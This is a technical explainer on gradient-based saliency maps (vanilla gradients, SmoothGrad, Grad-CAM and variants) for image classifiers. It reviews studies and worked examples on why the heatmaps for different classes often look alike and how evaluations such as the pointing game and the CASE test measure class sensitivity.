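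The correction assumes independent fluctuations, so maps for different classes should also use different noise here, unlike in the main procedure. The correction becomes unreliable when agreement within a class is close to zero. Vanilla gradients have no noise setting, but a user can get repeated maps by adding a tiny amount of noise to the image. The ratio then describes images close to the original rather than the original alone.

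### Controls for position, edges and retraining

Maps of many different pictures are bright near the middle because photographers put their subjects there, and this makes maps similar regardless of class. A user can measure this centre bias by correlating the "boxer" map of one photograph with the "tiger cat" map of an unrelated one, and averaging over many such pairs. Any average correlation comes from position alone. If it is 0.2, a score of 0.25 for two classes on the same photograph shows little similarity beyond centre bias.

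Edges are harder to deal with because they belong to the particular image. Adebayo and colleagues showed how they can enter a gradient map without any training. They analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU, and an output that adds up all the responses. Away from the image border, the derivative at pixel (i, j) is

Σ_k Σ_l a(i+k, j+l) w(k, l), with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where w contains the filter's weights and each a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is open and 0 if it is closed. In a uniform region, all the gates are in the same state, so every derivative is the same. At an edge, the gates form a different pattern, so the derivative changes and the edge appears in the map. They suggest that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks.

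Running a standard edge detector on the photograph gives a third map to compare with the other two. If r_ab is the correlation between the class maps, and r_ae and r_be are their correlations with the edge map, then the correlation that remains after allowing for edges is

(r_ab − r_ae r_be) / √[(1 − r_ae²)(1 − r_be²)].

Suppose two class maps have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with the edge map. After controlling for the edge map, the correlation between the class maps is (0.6 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.22, so edges account for most of the similarity. The network may still have used those edges as evidence for both classes, and this calculation can't show whether it did.

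Maps from a single network can usefully be compared with maps from retrained copies. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of each of several networks, varying only the random starting weights and the random choices made during training. For each image, they divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation between copies. For input gradients, this signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 across three architectures and two datasets, so the variation was larger than the average map. For one picture of a golf ball, they showed maps from single networks, chosen because they differed, and the highlighted areas barely overlapped with those in the average map.

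If the ratio is s, the cosine between the signed maps of two copies is roughly s²/(1 + s²), which is 0.16 to 0.26 for these gradients. Averaging over noise helped only somewhat. SmoothGrad, run on top of integrated gradients, had ratios between 0.47 and 0.88. Grad-CAM at the top layer had ratios between 0.82 and 3.17. Part of that advantage may come from its maps having no negative values, since any brightness common to all copies counts as signal.

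These numbers provide a baseline for judging how much a change of class alters the map. If the signed maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" in one network have a cosine similarity of 0.25, and the "boxer" maps from two retrained copies also have a cosine similarity of 0.25, then changing the class alters the map about as much as retraining the network. The "boxer" map from one copy can also be compared with the "tiger cat" map from another. If they are as similar as the two copies' "boxer" maps, the part of the map that stays the same after retraining is not specific to the class.

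Separately trained copies of a network can give different maps without any of them being wrong, because each copy has its own gradient. A user who wants to know how one deployed classifier works should study that classifier. But variation between copies undermines claims about the animals themselves, so a user should check that several trained copies agree before concluding that the ears distinguish boxers from tiger cats. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging maps over tens of networks, and estimate that averaging over 30 improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5.

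### Why the weight-randomisation test is not enough

Vanilla gradients pass the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, but passing doesn't show that a method's maps are specific to a class. Suppose a method ignores which class the user selects and always displays the gradient of the average logit, Jᵀw̄. This map depends on every layer of the network, so randomising the weights changes it and the method passes, even though its maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" are identical.

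Sixt and colleagues describe a less extreme case from practice. They tested a composite method that applies a gradient-like rule in the final fully connected layers of VGG-16 and a rule favouring positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Randomising the weights changed the method's maps, but the fine structure of the image stayed the same. The later layers could only strengthen or weaken some regions of it.

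Failing the test can be more informative. In a network with one linear layer after its features, the class affects the map only through that layer's weights. If a method's map stays the same when random numbers replace those weights, it can't depend on the class. Guided backpropagation comes close to this. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that part of the insensitivity Adebayo and colleagues reported came from a bug in the original code, which kept the maps identical when the early layers changed. The experiments by Sixt and colleagues still showed insensitivity to the later layers, which is the part relevant to class.

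Randomizing the final layer is the stage of the test most like changing the class. It compares Jᵀw_k with Jᵀr, where r is a random vector, while changing the class compares Jᵀw_k with Jᵀw_j. The Jacobian is the same in all three products, but the weight vectors of two real classes can share a component that a random vector would lack. A method's heatmap can therefore change a lot when the final-layer weights are randomized and only slightly when the class changes from one dog breed to another.

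*FedXCrop* (2026) measures this stage for SmoothGrad on 40 images of apple leaves, using a network trained to recognise crop diseases. It reports the average rank correlation between the original maps and those made after randomising progressively more of the network.

| Layers randomised | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.81 | 0.37 |
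| Also the next group of blocks | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Whole network | 0.26 | 0.18 |

With random classifier weights, the SmoothGrad maps still ranked the pixels in much the same order. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the check and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. In the later rows, the correlation fell to 0.26 once the whole network was randomised. Randomising the network doesn't change the photograph's edges, which suggests that they alone did not produce the similarity. Most of the similarity disappeared when the randomisation reached the feature blocks directly below the last one, so it seems to depend on what those blocks had learned.

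A shared Jacobian and a common envelope would produce this pattern in magnitude maps. Signed maps would probably not show it, because random final-layer weights are as likely to reverse a derivative's sign as to preserve it. The experiment used a small sample and one network with a narrow set of classes, and it did not vary the class. A direct test would keep all the weights fixed and compare SmoothGrad maps of the same leaves for two diseases.

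## Comparing input gradients with layer-based maps on the same network

When vanilla-gradient maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" look alike, running Grad-CAM on the same network and photograph will often produce separate maps covering the dog and the cat. Both methods backpropagate from the same logits, so the network must contain information that separates the two animals. But Grad-CAM stops the backward pass sooner and treats the derivatives differently, which affects how similar the maps for the two classes are.

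### How Grad-CAM builds its map

Let A_m(i, j) be the value of feature map m at row i and column j of the last convolutional layer, and let Z be the number of positions in each map. Grad-CAM computes its heatmap for class c in four steps.

1. Backpropagate from the logit f_c to this layer and stop there. Every position of every feature map now has a derivative.
2. Average the derivatives of each feature map over all its positions, which gives one weight per feature map: α_c,m = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂f_c/∂A_m(i, j).
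3. Add up the feature maps with these weights, keeping the signs, and set negative totals to zero: L_c(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_m α_c,m A_m(i, j) ).
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Its features can represent parts of objects, while the fully connected layers after it discard position. They added the ReLU to keep only the features that raise the chosen class's score, and they expected positions with negative values to belong to other categories in the image. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately.

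In Grad-CAM, the classes still share most of the calculation. The feature maps A_m are the same for every class, as the Jacobian is, and only the weights α_c,m change. The Grad-CAM maps for two classes differ if some feature maps are active on the dog and others on the cat, and they can coincide if the important feature maps are active in the same place.

For some networks, the Grad-CAM map has an exact meaning. ResNet-50 passes the average of each feature map to a linear layer with weights w_c,m. Changing the order of the two sums gives

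f_c = Σ_m w_c,m (1/Z) Σ_i,j A_m(i, j) + b_c = (1/Z) Σ_i,j [ Σ_m w_c,m A_m(i, j) ] + b_c.

The expression in square brackets, divided by Z, is one position's contribution to the logit. The logit's derivative with respect to A_m is w_c,m/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM before its ReLU is exactly this contribution. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), uses the weights w_c,m directly, but it works only on networks that end in this way. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers with ReLU gates after the last convolution, so its Grad-CAM map only approximates each position's contribution.

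In the four-pixel dog-cat example, the Grad-CAM maps for the two classes differ more than the vanilla-gradient maps do. Suppose the "dog", "cat" and "fur" features are now feature maps over the four positions, each with a single unit of activation, at positions 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The logit adds up each map and multiplies the totals by the class weights, which are (2, −1, 1) for dog and (−1, 2, 1) for cat. The weighted sums of the maps are (2, −1, 1, 0) and (−1, 2, 1, 0), and the ReLU turns these into the Grad-CAM maps (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0). Their cosine is 0.2, compared with 0.93 for the vanilla-gradient magnitude maps.

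### Depth, activations and sign

Grad-CAM uses a different layer from the vanilla gradient, includes the activations, and replaces absolute values with a signed sum. Making these changes one at a time in the dog-cat example shows that they contribute unequally to the difference between the dog and cat heatmaps.

| Map | Dog | Cat | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient at the pixels | (2, 1, 3, 0) | (1, 2, 3, 0) | 0.93 |
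| Largest absolute gradient at the last layer | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient times activation at the last layer, summed, then absolute values | (2, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 1, 0) | 0.83 |
| The same sum with negative values set to zero (Grad-CAM) | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0.2 |

Taking the gradient at the last layer, with no other change, makes the maps identical. The derivative of the dog logit with respect to the dog feature map is 2 at all four positions, including those without a dog, because the logit adds up the positions. The gradient at this layer depends on the class but has no spatial pattern until it is multiplied by the activations.

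Stopping at the last layer does help once the activations are included, because the fur slope that dominated both input gradients is part of the Jacobian, which Grad-CAM never uses. Most of the remaining drop, from 0.83 to 0.2, comes from how the sign is handled. The cat position counts against "dog", so its value of −1 becomes 0 instead of 1.

The signs of derivatives are also easier to interpret at this layer. A negative derivative at a pixel may only mean that the ball in the photograph is darker than its background. After a ReLU, activations are zero or positive, so a positive derivative on an active feature means that strengthening the feature would raise the score, whatever the lighting.

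Class information also exists before the last layer. For the three features to have an activation of 1, the first three pixel values must be 1, 1 and 1/3. Multiplying the signed input gradients by these values gives (2, −1, 1, 0) and (−1, 2, 1, 0), the same as the sums at the last layer. They match because each feature in the example depends on one pixel. In a real network, each feature depends on thousands of pixels whose products have mixed signs, so the products may look like noise even if their local sums separate the classes well.

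### A study with human raters

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They took photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation set that contained exactly two labelled categories, and made maps for each category with VGG-16 and AlexNet. They then asked 43 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers which of the two categories each map depicted. The test compared four methods of making maps on 90 image-category pairs, and each map received nine ratings.

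| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| DeconvNet | 53.33% |
| DeconvNet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

This study is good indirect evidence that Grad-CAM is more class-discriminative than gradient maps, and people often cite it for that claim. The evidence is indirect because the study included neither vanilla gradients nor Grad-CAM by itself. Each combined map is the pixel-by-pixel product of a fine-grained map and the enlarged Grad-CAM map. Guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for every class, so Grad-CAM must have supplied nearly all of the class information in that product.

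The effect was modest in absolute terms. Guessing between two categories would give 50% accuracy, and the workers were wrong about the combined maps nearly four times in ten. If ratings of the same map tend to agree, the standard error with 90 maps per method is about 5 percentage points. The guided backpropagation result is then compatible with guessing, and the 61.23% for the combined maps is about two standard errors above 50%.

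### Why images with one object cannot settle the matter

Many comparisons measure how well a map locates an object. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest region where a Grad-CAM map exceeded 15% of its maximum, and compared it with the true box on ImageNet validation images. For VGG-16's top prediction, the error rate was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 61.12% for the vanilla gradient, even though a separate segmentation program turned the gradient's scattered dots into a region.

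Most ImageNet photographs show objects of only one labelled class, so a method could score well on localisation by outlining the foreground object, whichever class the user chose. A better score on these images can mean that a method is less noisy, or that it fills in the object's interior instead of marking its edges.

A useful test needs at least two classes in the picture and a score that falls if the map stays the same for each class. One variant of the pointing game does this by including classes that are absent from the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues made a map for each of a network's five most likely classes and let the method reject a class if its map was faint enough everywhere. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and contrastive excitation backpropagation scored 60.30%, but Selvaraju and colleagues did not test the vanilla gradient.

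### The Pointing Game at each method's best layer

Rebuffi and colleagues included both methods in the ordinary pointing game, which counts a hit when the brightest point lands on the named object. They used the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 and computed every method at several layers, not just its usual one. The table shows the percentage of hits at each method's best single layer. "Difficult" refers to the subset in which the named object is small and at least one other class is present.

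| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (largest absolute value) | 83.9 | 70.3 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| NormGrad | 84.6 | 72.2 | 81.9 | 64.8 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 | 77.0 | 86.0 | 72.6 |
| Linear approximation | 90.2 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 74.0 |

On the difficult ResNet-50 images, Grad-CAM scores 12 points higher than the gradient. On VGG-16, the two methods differ by 7.6 points on the difficult images, where the class of the map matters more, although they tie at 86.6% on all images.

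These scores are for the gradient at its best layer, not for the usual vanilla-gradient map. In ResNet-50, the gradient did best at the second of four groups of layers. On all the VGG-16 images, it did best at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM also did best. So with VGG-16, computing the gradient at that layer was enough to match Grad-CAM on ordinary photographs but not on the difficult ones, where the gradient scored at most 66.4% at any layer tested.

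The middle rows help separate the effect of activations from that of sign. NormGrad multiplies the size of the gradient at each position by the size of the activations there, which drops the sign. On the difficult images, it scored 1.9 points higher than the gradient with ResNet-50 and 1.6 points lower with VGG-16. Selective NormGrad discards the negative products before measuring their size, and it scored higher than NormGrad by 4.8 points with ResNet-50 and 7.8 with VGG-16. Linear approximation, which keeps the signs, gained a further 4.9 and 1.9 points respectively, reaching Grad-CAM's level.

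Activations therefore seem to help mainly by making the sign useful. The sign does not help on its own either, since summing the signed derivatives without activations scored even lower than the gradient's absolute values. But each method used its own best layer, and NormGrad's was earlier than selective NormGrad's, so depth may explain some of the gain.

The pointing game cannot measure the effect of Grad-CAM's final ReLU, because setting negative values to zero doesn't move a map's brightest point if the map has any positive values. The ReLU can still greatly change how similar two whole maps look, as it did in the dog-cat example.

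### Why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers

Grad-CAM loses its advantage when it is applied at any layer other than the last convolutional one. With ResNet-50, its pointing-game score was worse at every earlier layer, and at most of those layers it was lower than the score for always pointing at the centre of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues also show "tiger cat" maps from several depths of VGG-16, and only the last layer gives a meaningful one.

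They attribute this to the averaging in step 2, which gives each feature map one weight for the whole picture, so the feature map itself has to distinguish the classes. A late feature map may be active only on cats, but an early one responds to edges on both the cat and the dog.

Suppose an edge feature map has an activation of 1 on both the dog and the cat. The derivatives of the dog logit at these two positions are 0.6 and −0.2, and those of the cat logit are −0.2 and 0.6. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives, which removes the difference between the classes: the average is 0.2 for both, so both maps are (0.2, 0.2). Multiplying each derivative by the activation at its own position would have given (0.6, −0.2) for "dog" and (−0.2, 0.6) for "cat".

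Averaging the derivatives at ResNet-50's last layer loses no information, because they are the same at every position. In VGG-16 they vary with position even at that layer, so averaging can lose information. The pointing-game scores suggest that this matters little on ordinary photographs, because linear approximation, which does not average, scored only half a point higher than Grad-CAM on the difficult VGG-16 images.

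### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele argue in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that the usual comparison is unfair because Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, whereas an input gradient has to account for every layer. They therefore ran each method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

The main test uses two-by-two grids of photographs, with each photograph in a grid from a different class. It includes only photographs that the network classified correctly with a confidence of at least 0.99. For each class in a grid, the score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in that class's quarter. The 500 grids gave 2,000 maps per method.

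This score measures class sensitivity much more directly than a score based on a box around a single object. If a method produced the same map for all four classes, each score would be the share of that map in one quarter. The four shares add up to 1, so the average score would be exactly 0.25, however well the map outlined the objects.

At the input layer, all the gradient methods did poorly, with positive values nearly as likely to lie outside the correct quarter as inside it. At the last layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients located the correct quarter about as well as Grad-CAM did. At a hidden layer, gradient times input means gradient times activation, which is the same as linear approximation. Rao and colleagues conclude that the apparent differences between some methods practically disappear when the methods are compared fairly.

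That conclusion needs qualifying because, with ResNet-18, the agreement between gradient times activation and Grad-CAM follows from the algebra. The last-layer derivatives are the same at every position, as in ResNet-50, so the two calculations can differ only in scale and in negative values, which do not affect the score. The VGG-11 result is more informative because that network's later layers are not linear.

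The gap also remained for the vanilla gradient. The supplement to *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that its score was constant at ResNet-18's last layer because every position receives an equal share of the gradient. Such a uniform map scores 0.25, the same as a method that ignores the class. In VGG-11, the last-layer gradient was very noisy, with a checkerboard pattern caused by max-pooling, and only slightly concentrated in the correct quarter. As in the second row of the dog-cat table, moving to the last layer does not help unless the map also uses the activations.

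Rao and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM at the input layer. It highlighted edges in all four quarters regardless of the class, and its median score was below 0.25. The only feature maps there are the red, green and blue values of the photograph, so the choice of class affects just three weights. Grad-CAM did even worse than vanilla gradients when it started from the pixels, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming vanilla gradients for similar maps.

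A method can score low on the grid even when its map accurately shows what the network used. All four photographs can influence every logit, so if the grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may use features of one dog as evidence for the other breed. Some maps that looked like failures highlighted features in another quarter of the grid that were consistent with the chosen class.

### Disconnecting parts of the image

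Rao and colleagues built a version of the test called DiFull to remove this ambiguity. It passes each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier, so the other three cannot affect its logit. Any brightness outside the correct quarter is therefore wrong. They put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right quarters to check whether a method simply highlights everything that resembles the class.

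The gradient methods scored almost perfectly at every layer, but Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the class. The error again comes from averaging the derivatives over the feature map. If a feature map has activations (1, 0, 0, 1) over the four quarters and the derivatives are (1, 0, 0, 0), the average derivative is 0.25 and the Grad-CAM map is (0.25, 0, 0, 0.25). The fourth quarter has no effect on the logit but appears as bright as the first. DiPart, a milder version of the test that lets features near the borders overlap with neighbouring photographs, gave very similar results.

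DiFull measures faithfulness, not class sensitivity. The gradient methods pass because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero by definition. The four classifiers also have separate Jacobians, one per photograph, whereas "boxer" and "tiger cat" get similar heatmaps because they share one Jacobian. A good score on DiFull therefore does not mean that vanilla gradients would separate two animals in an ordinary photograph. Grad-CAM's failure is also specific to networks where position affects the gradient at the last layer. In an unmodified ResNet, both copies of the class would contribute to the logit, so highlighting both would be correct.

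### Recovering the classes from pixel-level maps

Blurring can also test whether the class information is missing from the pixel-level maps or only hard to see. Rao and colleagues used a wide Gaussian filter to smooth the signed input-layer maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients. For VGG-11, blurring with a 257-pixel window on the 448-pixel grid image raised the score of integrated gradients above that of Grad-CAM at the last layer. In one picture of a dog and a wolf, the unblurred map for "dog" highlighted both animals, but after blurring gradient times input, only the dog had positive values.

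The blurred maps also succeeded and failed on the same pictures as Grad-CAM. With a 129-pixel window, the rank correlation between the grid scores of Grad-CAM and integrated gradients rose from 0.34 to 0.80 for VGG-11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 for ResNet-18.

Blurring a magnitude map emphasizes the broad pattern that different classes share. Blurring the signed products of gradient and pixel value instead lets positive and negative contributions cancel. Apart from bias terms, these products add up to the class logit. So if each part of the network's output depends on a limited area of the image, adding the products over an area of that size approximates that area's contribution to the logit.

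Blurring gradient times input gave no systematic improvement on ResNet-18, and the correlation with Grad-CAM never rose above 0.18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, because it centres each layer's values around zero, which makes their signs nearly arbitrary and leaves much of the evidence in the bias terms. When they added batch normalisation to VGG-11, blurring stopped helping there too. Blurring still improved integrated gradients on ResNet-18, so the class information was present at the pixels in some form.

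*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the comparison to seven convolutional networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and to every depth. The scores of gradient times input and integrated gradients improved steadily from the input to the last layer, while Grad-CAM's scores were poor until close to the last layer. This pattern held across all seven networks, so the effect of depth is not limited to the two small networks in the original study.

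The extension also added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of modified backward rules. One LRP configuration scored well at every layer, including the input. It treats positive and negative contributions equally in the fully connected layers and passes back only positive ones in the convolutional layers.

The result is compatible with the near-identical maps that Sixt and colleagues got from positive-only rules, because the later layers in a mixed configuration like this one can still strengthen or weaken whole regions, and a grid score measures that regional change. Rao and colleagues attribute the high scores to the convolutional layers preserving the signs from the last layer, so that the pixel-level map highlights the same regions as that layer. A method can therefore highlight the correct animal and still draw details that do not depend on the class.

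### SmoothGrad is mostly missing from these comparisons

None of these experiments compares ordinary SmoothGrad with Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues published before SmoothGrad existed, and Rebuffi and colleagues left it out of their pointing-game results. In their 2022 supplement, Rao and colleagues tested noise averaging only on integrated gradients and gradient times input, at the input layer, with 15 noisy copies. Even at the best noise level between 1% and 30%, noise averaging gave worse grid scores than blurring in every case except gradient times input on ResNet-18. These results are useful evidence about noise averaging, but they don't show how SmoothGrad performs with the plain gradient.

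*Playing the network backward* (2026) tests the plain gradient with noise averaging. Averaging over 50 noisy copies, with a noise level of 15% of the pixel range, raised the gradient's pointing-game score from 0.556 (interval 0.515–0.596) to 0.789 (0.756–0.821). The intervals are far apart, so averaging clearly helped the brightest point land on the object. But a less noisy map could achieve this by marking the foreground more reliably for every class, so the gain does not show that the maps for two classes became more different.

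*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) suits this question better because it rates SmoothGrad and last-layer Grad-CAM on the same mosaics of several images, using AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

SmoothGrad is probably closer to the vanilla gradient than to Grad-CAM. Like the vanilla gradient, it computes derivatives at the pixels and does not multiply them by activations, and users usually display its absolute values. Averaging removes unstable derivatives but leaves these three differences from Grad-CAM.

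### What coarse maps leave out

Grad-CAM separates the classes but loses detail. For VGG-16, the map is a 14-by-14 grid, so each value covers 256 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. For ResNet-50, the grid is 7 by 7 and each value covers 1,024 pixels. Enlarging the grid makes it smooth but adds no information. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that such a map can locate the cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat.

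Guided Grad-CAM adds detail to Grad-CAM's coarse map by multiplying it by guided backpropagation. In an image of a cat and a dog, the product for the cat class shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves the dog dark. But guided backpropagation would highlight those stripes for almost any class, and only the Grad-CAM map selects the region. If the Grad-CAM maps for two cat breeds cover the same animal, the combined maps would show the same details, and a user could wrongly take the stripes as evidence for one breed over the other.

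Coarse maps are also less faithful to the pixels. Enlarging a feature map assumes that each value describes the pixels directly underneath it, but a feature in a deep layer can depend on a much larger area. The Grad-CAM formula also omits the Jacobian, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the features. In the dog-cat example, Grad-CAM ranks the dog position (2) above the fur position (1) for "dog", although a small change to the fur pixel moves the dog logit by 3 units per unit of change, compared with 2 for the dog pixel. Both rankings are correct because the vanilla gradient measures sensitivity, while Grad-CAM measures contribution to the score. Two similar input-gradient maps can therefore be accurate even if the Grad-CAM maps differ.

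Hiding patches of an image gives an independent check on how much each region contributes to the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with 2,510 photographs and compared the drops in class score with each method's maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better, but both correlations are low, and a patch-based test suits its coarse maps. The comparison did not include vanilla gradients.

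A Grad-CAM map can also highlight the right object when the network gives that object's class a very low probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat so that VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of both animals fell below 10⁻¹⁶, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still covered the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, which is reasonable if the purpose is to find the animals, but neither map helps much to explain why the network predicted "airliner".

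Rebuffi and colleagues recovered some of the detail missing from last-layer maps by multiplying together linear-approximation maps from several depths, giving more weight to layers whose features predicted the class more accurately. With their best weightings, the pointing-game score on the difficult images rose from 81.9% to 83.8% for ResNet-50 and from 74.5% to 77.4% for VGG-16. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, even the best combination lowered the score from 74.0% to 67.8%, because Grad-CAM's maps from earlier layers had lost class information.

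## When layer-based maps also look alike across classes

Grad-CAM separated the dog from the cat because each class relied mainly on a feature map that was active on only one of the animals. If both classes rely mostly on a feature they share, their Grad-CAM maps look alike too. In the four-pixel dog-cat example, suppose both classes' weight on the fur feature rises from 1 to 4 and everything else is unchanged. The Grad-CAM maps become (2, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 2, 4, 0), and their cosine similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

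### How two classes get the same map at the last layer

In a network such as ResNet-50, the weights that Grad-CAM gives to the last feature maps are the classifier's own weights, up to a constant factor. Two classes with similar classifier weights will therefore get similar maps, as Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Finer-CAM*. They trained linear classifiers on top of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and compared the weight vectors of all the classes. The average similarity was low, but each class had some others with similar weights. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the map for the correct class was nearly identical to the map for "grandala", another blue bird. The blue body raises both logits, while the main difference between the species is the colour of the wings. This one example doesn't show how often such pairs occur.

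Two classes with different weights can also get the same map. Suppose a photograph contains one object and all the active feature maps have the same spatial pattern s(i, j), so that A_m(i, j) = a_m s(i, j). Before its ReLU, the Grad-CAM map for class c is then proportional to

Σ_m w_c,m A_m(i, j) = (Σ_m w_c,m a_m) s(i, j).

The class affects only the number in brackets. If that number is positive for two classes, their maps are identical after the software rescales them to between 0 and 1. Real feature maps differ more than this, but on a 7-by-7 grid, a dog's head may cover only a few cells, so features of the head have little room to be active in different places.

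### The CASE study

Williamson and colleagues tested how often this happens in four trained networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large), using photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-100. For each network and dataset, they drew 1,000 validation images at random and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each remaining image, they made one map for the most likely class and one for the second most likely, and calculated what share of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps had in common.

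A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50% on a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the images by how far their overlap is from 50% and compares the ranks of those above and below. The methods tested were Grad-CAM, four variants that weight the feature maps differently, and the paper's own method, CASE (Contrastive Activation for Saliency Estimation). One of the variants, ScoreCAM, masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting change in the class score as that map's weight.

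The table shows the p-values for the ImageNet networks. A value below 0.05 is a pass. The last two columns are for two layers of DenseNet-201.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | <0.0001 | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 |
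| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, and only at one of the two layers. For CIFAR-100, Williamson and colleagues retrained DenseNet-201 from five random seeds, and every method passed each time.

### How much the maps overlap

P-values don't measure how similar two maps are, so they can't establish that the maps from many of these methods are nearly identical, as Williamson and colleagues describe them. With hundreds of images, even a small departure from 50% is statistically significant. If the overlap varied between images with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average of 46% over 800 images would give a p-value below 0.0001. Such a method would pass the test easily, although its two maps would still share nearly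 half of their brightest pixels, compared with only 5% by chance.

Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not normally show that it is true, so Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt is inconclusive. The typical overlap there could be slightly above or below 50%. The p-values of 1 for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 are more informative. In a one-sided test, a p-value that rounds to 1 means that the opposite test would have been highly significant, so the overlaps on these networks tended to exceed 50%. But typical overlaps of 60% and 95% could both produce a p-value of 1, and only the second would justify calling the maps nearly identical. The signed-rank test also strictly tests the median only if the scores are symmetric around it.

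The coarse grid makes the overlap sensitive to small shifts. The brightest 5% of a 224-by-224 map would fill a square patch about 50 pixels wide. Each cell of a 7-by-7 grid is 32 pixels wide, so moving this patch sideways by one cell reduces the overlap from 100% to about 36%. A method could therefore pass because the brightest cell moved from a dog's muzzle to its ear, even if the two heatmaps were otherwise nearly the same.

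High overlap can also be correct, because a network's second choice is often similar to its first. Williamson and colleagues show, for example, a green lizard with "American chameleon" as the runner-up and a valley with "cliff". The reported results combine all class pairs, so they can't show how much of the overlap comes from evidence the classes share. Plotting each pair's overlap against the similarity of its classifier weights would help estimate this.

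Williamson and colleagues did not test vanilla gradients or SmoothGrad, so their results don't show how either method compares with Grad-CAM. Vanilla-gradient maps might even pass the test more easily just because they are grainy. Their brightest pixels are scattered dots that would have to match individually to overlap, whereas two smooth patches overlap if they are in roughly the same place. A pass for this reason would not show that the maps distinguish between classes.

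### Why changing DenseNet's layer reversed the result

Williamson and colleagues attribute the passes on DenseNet-201 to sparse activation. They counted a channel (one feature map) as active if its average value over the image exceeded 0.001. At the last convolution, fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. At the final normalisation layer, where Grad-CAM did not pass, the count peaked at around 1,050, which they describe as nearly all the channels. They conclude that the last convolution has a small set of highly class-specific features and that normalisation makes the activations more uniform across classes.

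These counts mean little without the width of each layer. In DenseNet, introduced in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), each layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers in its block and adds only a few of its own. This number, the growth rate, is 32 in the paper's ImageNet networks. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.densenet*, whose layer names match those in the CASE study, the last convolution of DenseNet-201 also has 32 output channels. Adding up the channels through the four blocks gives 1,920 at the final normalisation layer.

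Twenty active channels out of 32 is 62%, and 1,050 out of 1,920 is 55%, so the last convolution may be about as active, relative to its width, as the layer where Grad-CAM did not pass. The code also has no ReLU directly after the last convolution, so its outputs can be negative. A channel with large negative values would count as inactive even though it carries information. The individual channels might still be unusually class-specific, but the counts are not evidence of that.

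A simpler explanation for the passes may be that Grad-CAM at the last convolution covers only 32 of the 1,920 features the classifier uses, or 1.7%, and leaves out the evidence in the other 1,888. In the dog-cat example with a fur weight of 4, suppose Grad-CAM used a layer that contained the dog and cat features but not the fur feature. The maps would be (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), with a cosine of 0. They would separate the classes perfectly but omit the fur, which contributes 4 of the dog logit's total of 5.

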